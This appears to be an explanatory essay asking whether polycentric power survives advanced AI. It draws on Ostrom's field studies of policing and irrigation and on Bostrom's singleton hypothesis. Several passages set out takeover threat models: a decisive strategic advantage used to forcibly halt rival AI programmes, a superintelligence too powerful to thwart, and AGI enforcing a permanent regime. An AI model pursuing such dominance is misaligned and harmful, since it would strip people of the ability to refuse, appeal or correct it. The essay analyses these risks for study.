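# Can Polycentric Power Survive Advanced AI, or Does Capability Favour Centralization?

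## What is a polycentric order, and what would count as its survival?

In a polycentric order, several centres of authority decide independently, overlap in what they govern, and take account of one another under shared rules. Common examples are federal countries, markets and the scientific community. A centre is a body that can make and enforce decisions without another body's permission, such as a state, a court, a city or a firm, including one that develops AI. Centralization is a shift of decision rights, or of the resources that back them, from many centres to fewer.

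Advanced AI may make coordination so easy that one centre can direct work that used to need many, and it may give whoever holds the most capable systems an advantage that nobody else can match. Some people therefore expect a single dominant power, while others expect rivals to keep one another in check. Much of that dispute depends on what counts as one power or many.

### Where the idea comes from

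In a polycentric order, many people or bodies act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules, whereas in a directed order a superior gives commands to subordinates. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom summarizes this contrast in *Polycentricity* (1972) and credits the word to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who brought it into social theory in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Botanists had already used it for plants with several reproductive cells instead of one, according to *An Introduction to Polycentricity and Governance* (2019). Polanyi's model was science, where researchers share an ideal, truth, which no authority can translate into orders. Progress therefore depends on many people putting different ideas into practice, as Aligica and Tarko explain in an article also called *Polycentricity* (2012).

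Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren had already applied the idea to American cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). Reformers of the time complained that a metropolis had "too many governments and not enough government", and wanted to merge its cities, counties and special districts into one unit, which the paper nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren described the existing arrangement as a polycentric political system, with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They wrote that whether the centres actually act independently is an empirical question, and that they form a system only to the extent that they compete, make contracts, cooperate and have somewhere to take their disputes. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that can hand authority to one another, relates its own idea of governance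 to this definition.

Los Angeles was their main example. After Lakewood incorporated in 1954, it and other new cities bought most of their municipal services from Los Angeles County. The county sold policing in units, each consisting of a patrol car on continuous duty and the services that support it. A city could buy from the county, hire a private firm to sweep its streets, contract with a neighbouring city, or do the work itself. Smog drifted across city limits, so county-wide districts took charge of controlling it, and the state of California later did more and more of the work. Cities that pumped water from the same underground basins sued one another in the state courts, and the judgments came to form much of the region's water policy. No single authority ran the region, but its governments and agencies had regular ways of dealing with one another.

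Ostrom and colleagues thought nobody could say in advance whether such a system governs better than Gargantua. Elinor Ostrom and others later compared the two in field studies.

By 1972 Vincent Ostrom thought the earlier article had neglected the rules. Cities can sue one another only because a body of law applies to all of them. He therefore made rules central to the definition and added that no single office in a polycentric political system has a final monopoly over the legitimate use of force, whereas in a monocentric system one office or decision structure does.

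An old objection to that condition, made by Thomas Hobbes and the jurist John Austin, is that whoever makes and enforces the law must stand above it. If they were right, every polycentric order would rest on a monocentric one, and the many centres would keep their powers only as long as the central authority allowed. Ostrom's reply comes from Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, who defended the proposed American constitution in *The Federalist*. Their scheme divides enforcement among several bodies, each able to hold the others to the constitution, so it needs no specialized enforcer. It does need citizens who will break an unconstitutional law and risk punishment. This is a fair account of how shared rules could bind everyone, including the rulers, but it relies heavily on courts and a written constitution, and the international system has much less of either.

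### What a polycentric order is not

"Multipolar" describes a world with several powers of comparable strength, whether or not they overlap or share rules. Four armed states behind closed borders, with no treaty or court between them, would be multipolar but not polycentric. A polycentric order also doesn't need powers of comparable strength. Lakewood bought services from Los Angeles County, which was far larger, but it could switch to other providers.

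A polycentric order also differs from a decentralized one. A ministry that passes decisions to its regional offices has decentralized them, but it can take them back. Centres in a polycentric order hold their authority in their own right. The difference could be easy to miss with AI, since one owner might let thousands of AI agents make their own choices and still be able to switch them all off.

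Anarchy is harder to distinguish from a polycentric order, because both lack a single enforcer. Aligica and Tarko separate them by whether working rules exist. They count stateless societies as polycentric if they keep the peace through rules their members find useful, and exclude those that collapse into violence. They propose three necessary conditions for a polycentric order: its centres practise different methods rather than only arguing for them, its centres make day-to-day decisions independently of any higher level, and the people under the rules see some use in keeping them. On this account, a polycentric order can end either with one centre in command or with many centres and no rules. If several AI powers survived by permanently sabotaging one another, the order would have ended in the second way.

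### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the monocentric extreme at the scale of the world a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart.

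A decisive strategic advantage is one possible route to that position. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition, a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", and tightens it to the very demanding standard of having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. A state or company with this advantage could decline to use it, in which case no singleton would form. A singleton could also form without anyone holding such an advantage, through slow agreement among governments that want a common authority. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, but that prediction is not part of the definition.

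Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. If the singleton were a machine, it could confine itself to enforcing a few background conditions, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it. The number of parliaments, courts and companies in a future world would therefore be weak evidence that it was polycentric. Whether it was would depend on who could overrule whom, and on which subjects. Suppose a world authority left all these institutions in place and stepped in only once a decade. If it could cancel any of their decisions and they could cancel none of its own, that world would still have one centre at the top.

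Bostrom also counts as a singleton a universal, self-enforcing moral code, provided it is prescriptive enough to make the whole world act in a coordinated, goal-directed way. Such a world has no ruler, only many agents under shared rules, so it closely resembles a polycentric order. Ostrom's account offers one way to tell them apart, since it requires that people can revise the basic rules and that the rules leave each centre real choices. A global treaty on AI would leave room for both if it were loose, but not if it fixed every important decision in advance and could not be amended.

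### Three levels

Centres of authority exist at several scales, and claims about AI and power often concern only one of them. Three levels need separate treatment.

- Organisations and markets, where the centres are firms, professional bodies, user associations and teams of people or AI agents.
- Institutions within a state, where they are legislatures, courts, provinces, cities, agencies and parties.
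- The world of states and AI developers, where they are governments and the few companies whose systems could shift the balance between governments.

An AI developer can appear at more than one level. It competes for customers as a firm, and it may also affect the balance of power among states.

Power can be polycentric at one level and not at another. Most companies are run by command internally but compete with one another. A world of five dictatorships would be polycentric internationally but not within each country, while Bostrom's democratic world republic would have the opposite pattern. Ostrom warned against carrying predictions across markets, elections and international relations because participants in each face very different strategic calculations. A firm that loses to its competitors can close, and a court will divide what remains. A party that loses an election can usually stand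 again. A state that loses a war may cease to exist, and no higher court is sure to prevent it. Evidence that firms stay numerous as AI gets cheaper is therefore weak evidence that states will too.

The levels affect one another. Aligica and Tarko describe a conjecture of Ostrom's that polycentricity in one area creates pressure for it in others: markets with many participants seem to call for independent courts, independent courts for divided politics, and divided politics for an enforceable constitution. They add that monocentric control may spread in the same way. This is a hypothesis about tendencies, and they do not measure how strong those tendencies are. If it is roughly right, losing independent centres at one level is a reason to examine the others closely, though it does not prove that they will be lost too.

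### Four tests of survival

A polycentric order rarely ends on a clear date, so it helps to have tests that a declining one would start to fail. Four tests follow from the definitions above.

1. Refusal: each centre can refuse what another centre demands of it.
2. Exit or appeal: those whom a centre governs can leave it, or can appeal to another centre that is able to act.
3. No abolition: no centre can abolish the others on its own authority.
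4. Recovery: after a shock, several working centres remain or form again.

A city that loses a lawsuit cannot refuse to comply, so the test concerns only refusals of decisions that the shared rules leave to the centre itself. Ostrom held that independence depends on being able to use a veto, and water agencies in southern California negotiated knowing that any of them could block a deal. But each agency feared that open conflict would bring in the state legislature, and Ostrom and colleagues observed that this fear narrowed every agency's choices and pushed the talks into secrecy. A veto gives an agency little independence if using it would do the agency too much harm, so the test has to cover the consequences of refusing as well as whether the law permits it.

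Exit is easiest at the smallest scale. A household can move to the next suburb, a citizen may find it hard to change countries, and nobody on Earth could leave the reach of a world government. Aligica and Tarko do not consider free exit necessary for a polycentric order, though they judge systems that restrict it more vulnerable to breakdown. Appeal can therefore stand in for exit. In the federal system that Ostrom describes, a person wronged by one government can seek a legal, political or administrative remedy from another, but this is useful only if the first government does not control the second.

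The abolition test concerns the power a centre holds, whether or not it uses that power. An order still passes the test if its cities merge by consent under general rules. In the extreme form of a directed order, however, a superior can command one subordinate to destroy another. A decisive strategic advantage would give its holder that kind of power over rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert views, describes how the holder could forcibly stop every other AI programme, by threat or by military action. Even if the holder chose to leave its rivals alone, their survival would depend on its goodwill.

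Los Angeles also provides an example of recovery. The city built the region's first major aqueduct alone, then used the water to force neighbouring areas to join it. Those areas ceased to exist as separate communities, which fails the abolition test in all but legal form. The resentment was strong enough to block any later project that lacked consent. When the region next needed water, from the Colorado River, a coalition of cities negotiated the terms and a new joint body, the Metropolitan Water District, built the aqueduct. The annexed areas did not regain their independence, but the city could no longer use water to force others to join. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies polycentric ideas to the governance of AI, expects overlapping centres to give resilience through redundancy. Redundancy helps only while some centres stay beyond the reach of whatever has gone wrong, as in Los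 Angeles, where enough communities were still independent to resist. Bostrom raises the possibility that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable, in which case recovery would be impossible.

A system can fail these tests even if all its formal centres are intact. Suppose a city has a mayor, a council, a prosecutor and several judges with separate legal powers, but a party boss decides who gets onto the ballot and gives them orders once they are in office. The council can't refuse the mayor, because both answer to the boss. A citizen can't get an independent hearing by appealing from the police to the court, because the boss controls both. If an official resists, the boss keeps them off the next ballot and someone more compliant takes the office. Ostrom describes this as a directed order laid on top of a formally polycentric one. Even without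 a boss, offices that all depended on one supplier of AI systems would be in much the same position if the supplier could steer them or cut them off.

American bosses built machines of this kind in several cities and states in the late nineteenth century, but none captured every centre in the country. Ostrom attributes this to the number of separate offices, constituencies and voting rules that a national boss would have had to master at once. The centres that the bosses had not captured gave reformers somewhere to start.

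## When do many centres govern well, according to field studies?

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades gathering evidence on whether many governments serve a metropolis better than one, a question the 1961 article had left open. She also studied whether people who share a fishery, a forest or a canal can govern it themselves. The evidence mostly favours many centres, but much of it comes from small groups living under fairly stable conditions, and advanced AI would change some of those conditions.

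### Small and large police departments

American reformers wanted to merge small police departments because they expected a large one to achieve economies of scale. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this by comparing similar neighbourhoods, some with a small department of their own and others under a large city force. They worked in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Using several indicators of performance, the researchers found no case in which a large, centralized department did better than smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods.

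A later study covered 80 metropolitan areas, so its findings are less likely to reflect a handful of unusual suburbs. Two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, contrary to the reformers' complaint about duplication. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments produced more from given inputs than the most efficient departments in areas with few. Radio communication and crime laboratories, however, were more efficient where only a few bodies supplied them.

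The studies suggest that the right scale depends on the task. Knowing the neighbourhood helps a patrol officer much more than it helps a crime laboratory, for example. Elinor Ostrom also thought that smaller cities could watch costs and performance more closely, that dissatisfied residents could move away, and that a small city could change its supplier, unlike a neighbourhood inside a large city.

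The studies measured how well police departments served people, not whether small departments can survive. State law protected the small departments, so no large force could conquer a suburb and absorb its police. We can learn little from how well many centres perform under that protection about what would happen if one centre could abolish the rest.

### Farmers and agencies in Nepal

Farmers near the source of an irrigation canal, called head-enders, can take water before it reaches the tail-enders at the far end. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, analysed how the two groups decide whether to maintain the canal, and how bargaining over that work can benefit both. Nepal is a good place to study this problem because farmers built and run many of its irrigation systems, while government agencies run others.

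The comparison eventually covered 183 farmer-managed and 48 agency-managed systems. Elinor Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* reports that 53% of the farmer-managed systems delivered adequate water predictably to the tail end, against 11% of the agency-managed ones. The farmers' systems were also generally in better repair, lost less water along the way and supported more intensive cropping. An official at the Ford Foundation, which funded the work, worried that farmers did better only because their systems were smaller. The researchers added larger farmer systems and smaller government ones, and the difference remained.

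Most of the agencies' systems had permanent headworks, the structures that divert a river into a canal, built from modern materials. Many farmers relied on dams of mud and wood that needed frequent rebuilding. Yet systems with permanent headworks performed worse on average. Elinor Ostrom's explanation is that farmers near the head of a canal need the labour of those at the tail to rebuild a traditional dam each year, which gives the farmers at the tail a say when everyone meets to divide up the work and the water. Permanent headworks save most of that labour, so the farmers at the head can soak their own fields first without having to consult those downstream.

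Modern engineering didn't always have this effect. Lining a canal with cement helped the farmers at the far end, because less water seeped away before reaching them. Elinor Ostrom thought permanent headworks could help too, if the engineers first learned what rights and duties the farmers already had.

Many centres did not govern well in an irrigation project at Chiregad, Nepal. According to Regmi, in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, the irrigation department built new headworks and lined canals in an area where five farmer-managed systems were already working. It then appointed a users' committee that included none of the systems' water managers. All five villages had received adequate water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

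These comparisons are observational, so agencies may have taken on sites that farmers had found too difficult, and controls for slope and size would only partly correct for that. Some farmer-managed systems also failed completely. Still, the size of the gap and the explanation based on labour make it hard to attribute the result to geography alone.

### Eight design principles

A canal is a common-pool resource, meaning it is hard to fence off and is depleted by use. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will destroy it, since each gains by adding animals and all share the damage. Many policymakers concluded that only a government or a private owner could prevent this. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the commons* (1990) answers with cases where self-government succeeded and cases where it failed. One success is Törbel, a Swiss village that governs its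 own alpine pastures, forests and irrigation channels. Its first recorded communal agreements date to 1224, according to Power Explained, a website on theories of power. The failures include Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where fishers never agreed on workable limits.

Her team had screened more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems. She expected to find particular rules that led to success, but the team found 27 different rules about who may use a resource and 112 about what they may take, and none worked everywhere. So she looked for more general features that long-lived institutions shared and failed ones lacked. She called these features design principles, though she did not mean that the farmers and fishers had them in mind.

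Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, later split three of the principles in two and tested the resulting set on 77 cases. A case fits a principle if the group followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. The last column gives the ratio of cases that fit to cases that do not.

| Principle | What it guards against | Fits per misfit |
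|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Outsiders taking what the members have conserved | Users 5.3; resource 2.2 |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions | Rules that fail in a drought; some members working for the gain of others | Local fit 5.0; proportion 10.0 |
| 3. A say in changing the rules for most people under them | Rules that are out of date or ignore local knowledge | 2.8 |
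| 4. Monitors who check on users and the resource, and who answer to the users | Hidden cheating; guards with no stake in the result | Presence 3.8; accountability 11.7 |
| 5. Penalties that start small and rise | Resentment over a first mistake; repeat offenders who get away with it | 2.3 |
| 6. Quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes | Quarrels that end cooperation | 3.2 |
| 7. Government recognition of the users' right to make rules | Officials overriding rules that work | 2.2 |
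| 8. Several nested layers of organisation where the resource is part of a larger system | Neighbouring groups damaging each other's share | 2.0 |

Together, the principles make other people's behaviour less uncertain. Farmers who can see their neighbours keeping to their turns have less reason to cheat, and if they do cheat, someone will probably notice. In some Peruvian and New Mexican systems, monitoring takes almost no effort because farmers irrigate one section at a time in public view.

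Accountable monitoring did best in the test, and a comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests why. In Jylachitti the users hired and paid two guards themselves, so the guards answered to the people who would suffer if they neglected their work. In Dhulikhel the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

Principles 7 and 8, which most concern relations between centres, are among the most weakly supported in the table. The result for nested layers falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The case evidence therefore supports local self-government more strongly than it supports polycentric order. Showing that many centres govern well together takes more evidence than examples of single villages running their forests well.

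### How well the principles predict success

Cox and colleagues also scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from abstract argument. These critics mainly objected that the principles were too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, which is hard to reconcile with a principle requiring clear boundaries.

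Scoring each principle separately does not show whether a group needs one of them or nearly all. To find out, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases. They used a stricter standard, counting a group as successful only if it avoided both damage to the resource and serious conflict or distrust. Splitting some of the principles made eleven in total, of which successful groups had 8.7 on average and unsuccessful ones 4.3.

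| Principles present | Irrigation | Fisheries | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than six | 30% succeeded | 0% | 20% |
| More than nine | 86% succeeded | 100% | 83% |

Baggio and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that cases with ten or eleven principles always succeeded, which does not match these rates. Either way, no single principle was enough for success. Rules that suited local conditions and benefits that matched contributions mattered most across all three resources, and graduated penalties improved the odds further. Clear limits on membership mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation systems.

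Only 27 of the 69 cases had information on every principle, and the conclusions about combinations of principles depend heavily on those 27. The direction of cause is also uncertain. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Similarly, successful groups could have meetings, monitors and fines because their members already trusted one another, which made these easier to set up.

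Field experiments deal with part of this problem. In Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis asked people from ten villages to play a game about harvesting from a forest. After practice rounds, people in five villages could talk face to face. In the other five, the researchers imposed a limit that would have been best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round. People under the imposed limit took more than people who could talk and had no limit. The limit was weakly enforced, though, and a well-enforced one might have done better.

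Local control does not always work. A comparison of 163 forests in several countries found no statistical difference in tree density between 76 government-protected forests and 87 under other arrangements. How closely users monitored a forest predicted its condition better than the type of owner did. Some stable forests deteriorated after governments imposed decentralization without informing local officials and users.

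### Where resilience might come from

Good performance in ordinary years is only part of the case for several centres. Supporters also expect them to cope better with shocks.

Many centres can govern well partly because they can run trials in parallel. If ten cities try ten ways of saving water, a bad idea harms one city and the others can copy a good one. A single authority can run pilot schemes too, but it chooses what to try and may be slow to admit that its own policy has failed. Local monitoring also helps because people near a problem often notice it first. When several bodies can do the same job, one may carry on if another breaks down, but it can take over the other's work only if it has the authority and resources to do so.

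The irrigation communities of northern New Mexico, called acequias, used outside courts as a backup when they could not settle disputes with one another, and they continued to do so under different national regimes. Some agreements that territorial courts approved more than a century ago are still the basis for sharing water. The acequias normally divide water by landholding, but in a drought they switch rules to make sure that every member gets enough to survive.

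These examples are encouraging, but they include only institutions that survived. Testing resilience properly would mean following many systems through shocks, including those that collapse. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed the field in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* and found that most studies cover two years or less, so few could show whether a polycentric system adapts over time. Resilience, the advantage that matters most for the survival of polycentric orders, is therefore one of the least tested.

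### Coordination costs, blurred responsibility and power

Baldwin and colleagues found plenty of evidence for both the benefits and the drawbacks of polycentric governance, but much less on why it works in one place and fails in another. As a partial answer, the political scientists Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby propose that a polycentric system needs things such as general rules that apply to all the centres, ways to hold them accountable, links between levels for learning, and several means of resolving conflict. Their list is a theoretical model, and short studies are a weak test of it.

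Coordination takes time and effort even when all the centres mean well. They have to find one another, share information and agree, and any centre with a veto can hold up the rest. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. If a river authority, a city and a farm ministry can all act against pollution, each can wait for the others, and a resident downstream may not know which to blame. A single authority can also neglect the river, but the resident knows where to complain.

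Unequal power is a more serious difficulty. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that many studies map the centres but leave out how unequal they are. They distinguish three kinds of power. Laws and formal rules confer power by design. People exercise pragmatic power when they interpret and apply the rules. Framing power is the ability to influence what others regard as the problem, and lobbyists and the media can have a great deal of it without any legal authority.

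The European Union's Water Framework Directive shows how pragmatic power can undo a formal design. Member states committed to good water quality through plans for each river basin, but local officials aligned with farming interests used their discretion to weaken the standards in individual basins. REDD+, a United Nations scheme that pays developing countries to preserve forests, had a similar problem. National governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders bypassed the safeguards for indigenous communities and exploited insecure land rights to capture the benefits.

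Morrison and colleagues add that a large number of centres can hide such capture. Two systems may look equally dispersed on paper even though decision-making is far more concentrated in one of them in practice.

Local elites could capture a central ministry too, and there might then be no second body to expose them, so capture is not clearly an objection to polycentric order itself. Morrison and colleagues themselves think that new coalitions and monitoring associations can make a polycentric system more accountable. Their success depends on resources that the dominant actors do not control, much as American reformers depended on the offices that party bosses had failed to capture.

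### The argument over climate change

The atmosphere is much harder to govern than a village forest because everyone uses it, nobody can fence it off, and no world government enforces limits. Elinor Ostrom argued that cities, firms, regions and households could start cutting emissions and should not wait for a single global treaty, partly because many cuts also bring local benefits such as cleaner air and lower energy bills. Success in one place could build trust and give others something to copy. She accepted that some would free-ride and that strict rules in one region could push emissions into another.

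The main problem is free-riding, because a city that cuts its emissions receives only a tiny share of the benefit to the climate, while a village that conserves its forest keeps most of the benefit. Local benefits make up some of the difference, but they may not justify the most expensive cuts. Several of the design principles are also hard to apply, because the atmosphere has no outsiders to exclude and the people who suffer most have little say over those who emit most.

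Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, call the potential of the polycentric approach well established for both reducing climate change and adapting to it. But they criticize its dominant versions for paying little attention to power, and the experience of REDD+ gives this criticism some support. Still, cities, provinces, religious leaders and campaign groups have influenced climate policy without controlling a national government. This is evidence that smaller centres can add action where a treaty is weak. It does not show that their combined efforts are enough, and there is no world with a strong global authority to compare with ours.

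### Which conditions would AI remove?

Restraint among AI developers resembles a common-pool resource problem, because each developer may gain by moving faster or spending less on safety while everyone shares the risk. Advanced AI itself is not such a resource, since copying a model does not use it up. The principles about monitoring, penalties and fair contributions could apply to developer restraint, and researchers have begun to test AI agents in shared-resource games and to propose similar institutions for AI. But most of the field cases involved small groups, slow change, members of comparable strength and a state in the background.

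Small group size is probably the easiest condition to do without. Nepal's Chhatis Mauja system serves 54 village units across more than 5,000 hectares, according to the food policy research institute IFPRI (2023), which makes it far larger than a group of neighbours. Regmi found no correlation between group size and collective action in one Nepalese district, though *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, a handbook chapter, still treats the effect of size as an unsolved puzzle. AI could help large groups by making it easier to monitor and communicate. Among states and developers, the number of leading participants is small anyway.

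AI threatens governance that adapts slowly. Farmers revise their rules over many seasons, and they usually lose part of a harvest to a bad rule before they can correct it. Rules for AI may fit one generation of systems and not the next, which is worrying because fit with local conditions was among the best predictors of success. Graduated penalties also work only if the group can withstand a first offence. If one breach lets a developer gain a lasting lead or cause irreversible harm, a small initial penalty won't protect the group. Faster monitoring by AI would help only if the members could also agree and act faster.

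Comparable strength is more complicated, because the field cases often contained large inequalities. Head-enders always had first access to the water, and Los Angeles County was far larger than Lakewood. The weaker side was protected because the stronger side needed something from it. Regmi found less collective action where incomes were more unequal, so inequality does do harm, but the permanent headworks suggest a more specific danger. They left the tail-enders' formal rights in place but removed the head-enders' reason to bargain with them. AI could do the same to workers, suppliers or smaller allies. Whether it does depends on which technology people build and what it replaces, as the lined canals show.

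The state's background role differs at each level. The field evidence applies fairly directly to firms, professional bodies and user associations, because they can still rely on courts and contracts. Inside a country, it applies for as long as the courts and other public bodies remain independent, which AI might itself affect. Among states, there has never been a background authority for AI to remove.

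## Why do some expect a single authority to end up on top?

States have no authority above them today, but Bostrom thinks that will probably change. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. Some of his premises support this prediction, but others are only reasons to want a singleton.

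### Bostrom's premises

Bostrom starts with a historical trend towards larger political units. Humans lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have more recently added regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continues, it leads to a single organisation for the whole world.

Technology could strengthen the trend. Better communication makes a large territory easier to govern, and better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, makes opponents easier to find. Bostrom also lists AI and mind control as technologies that could contribute. He concedes that cryptography might work against a singleton, at least one that relied on strong central control.

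He also argues that some problems may have no solution while there are many independent powers and none above them, such as arms races, a rush to use up the resources of space, and the danger that one state or small group acquires an overwhelming technology and uses it to harm everyone else. Support for a singleton might grow as these problems became more obvious, especially after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

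A single authority could emerge fastest if a breakthrough in AI, or in nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule, gave one actor a decisive strategic advantage.

| Premise | Predicts or recommends a singleton? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Political units have grown for millennia | Predicts | The growth continues until only one unit is left |
| Surveillance and communication are improving | Predicts, weakly | Someone uses them this way, and defences such as cryptography fail |
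| Some global problems need a singleton | Recommends | To become a prediction: governments see the need, agree on terms and give up their vetoes |
| One actor may make a decisive breakthrough | Predicts | The lead is large enough, and its holder uses it |

The usefulness of a singleton is poor evidence that one will form. Arms races are hard to stop because governments will not give up an advantage when their security is at stake, and they will be even less willing to give up their independence. Bostrom himself accepts that if a singleton's disadvantages outweighed its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely. The breakthrough premise avoids this difficulty because the leading actor needs nobody's consent. Whether a lead in AI could grow large enough for that depends on economics and on how rivals respond.

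### Has the world been moving towards one state?

A simple count of states would give Tuvalu the same weight as China, so Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* uses an "effective number", a measure that political scientists also apply to parties. It equals one divided by the sum of the states' squared shares of the world's land or people. Ten equal states give an effective number of ten. If one state has half the land and five others have a tenth each, the effective number is about 3.3.

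Over 5,000 years, the effective number of states fell from close to a million to 24 when measured by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population. The decline was roughly exponential, with sudden increases in the size of states around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. Taagepera extrapolated the trend to a single world state around the year 4000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) puts the date at around 3700 by area and 5000 by population. These two estimates are too far apart to fix a date, and neither is much help in predicting a century in which AI may change the conditions behind the trend.

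The recent past doesn't fit the trend well. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the new members were old countries that joined late, but most had been part of the European colonial empires, the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia. Dozens of small new states may barely affect the effective number, but the breakup of a large empire can raise it. The British Empire at its height held about a quarter of the world's land. If we count it as one unit, it alone would have kept the effective number by area at 16 or below. The number is now 24, so the world has moved away from a single state even on Taagepera's own measure.

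A trend that lasts for millennia can include a century of reversal. *Changes and Cycles in the Scale of Settlements and Polities*, by Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer, Alvarez and others, finds that every system of interacting polities swings between more and less centralization as large polities rise and fall, but that the long-term trend is towards fewer, larger ones. The swings can be fast. According to Taagepera, large polities stayed above half their peak size for a median of only 130 years.

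Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that history so far has always involved competing entities. The last merger, into a single world state, might also be harder than the earlier ones, because fear of an outside enemy has often pushed states together, and the last few states would have no outside enemy left.

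Bostrom's version of the trend also combines the scale on which people coordinate with the concentration of authority, though one can grow without the other. Alliances, trade bodies and treaty organisations have greatly increased the scale of coordination, but most of them cannot compel anybody. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has no army. Assadi notes that it helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons. A polycentric order consists of many overlapping bodies under shared rules, so growing coordination is only weak evidence for a singleton. The evidence would be stronger if such bodies began to enforce their decisions directly.

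### Would a singleton last?

Because the hypothesis is about what happens eventually, it depends heavily on how durable a singleton would be. Suppose that a singleton has a 5% chance of forming in any century and can never break up. After 5,000 years, the chance that one exists is about 92%. If it instead has a 20% chance of breaking up in any century, the chance that one exists at a given time settles at about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an outcome that is unlikely in any one century becomes nearly certain over time if nothing can undo it.

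Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanent mainly because of surveillance. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), adds an argument about succession. A totalitarian government lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While free countries exist, the government has to expose those future leaders to foreign ideas or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant at little risk. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

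AI might stop a regime's values from drifting. Assadi points out that values drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people, need not age. Its operators could copy it, protect the copies with error correction, and reset it to an earlier state if its goals changed. If such systems enforced the rules, a regime could outlast its founders. This is a better reason to expect a permanent regime than any in the history of empires, but it assumes that the builders can give an AI stable goals.

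Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that a world government might decay instead. Hanson, an economist, observes that large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually start again from scratch. Legal codes also grow more complex and harder to change, older firms grow more slowly, and civilizations rise and fall. But biospheres and competitive industries keep innovating, because new species and firms replace old ones. Hanson asks which group global governance belongs to, and suspects that very simple, modular institutions might decay least.

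Some direct evidence suggests that states decay. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) treated states like patients in a survival study. The sample covered 324 pre-modern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few to survive for millennia. The immediate causes included conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts.

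Conquest from outside is the only cause of collapse that a world state could not suffer. Most of Hanson's examples involve replacement, as when a better program drives out a tangled one or a younger firm takes customers from an old one. A decaying singleton might have nobody to replace it. The argument from decay is therefore a stronger reason not to want a singleton than to doubt that one would last. Decay would end a singleton only if it also weakened the means of control enough for provinces to break away or rebels to win. Hanson says armed rebellion is possible because a world government would have to hold together very different cultures.

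In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson is less confident that decay would bring down a world government. He thinks one built from today's institutions probably wouldn't last long. But he has long promoted futarchy, in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to reach them. If futarchy made large governments competent, a world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents comfortable might be very good at preventing rivals, while its culture slowly declined towards extinction.

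A faction could also capture a singleton, which would leave the world with one centre but put different people or a different ideology in charge. Bostrom describes what normally limits the damage when a single state goes bad: other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, foreign technology may seep in, and more successful societies may inspire reform. None of this would help against a bad singleton. A good one could keep a variety of societies inside it as a precaution, but they would depend on its goodwill.

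### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

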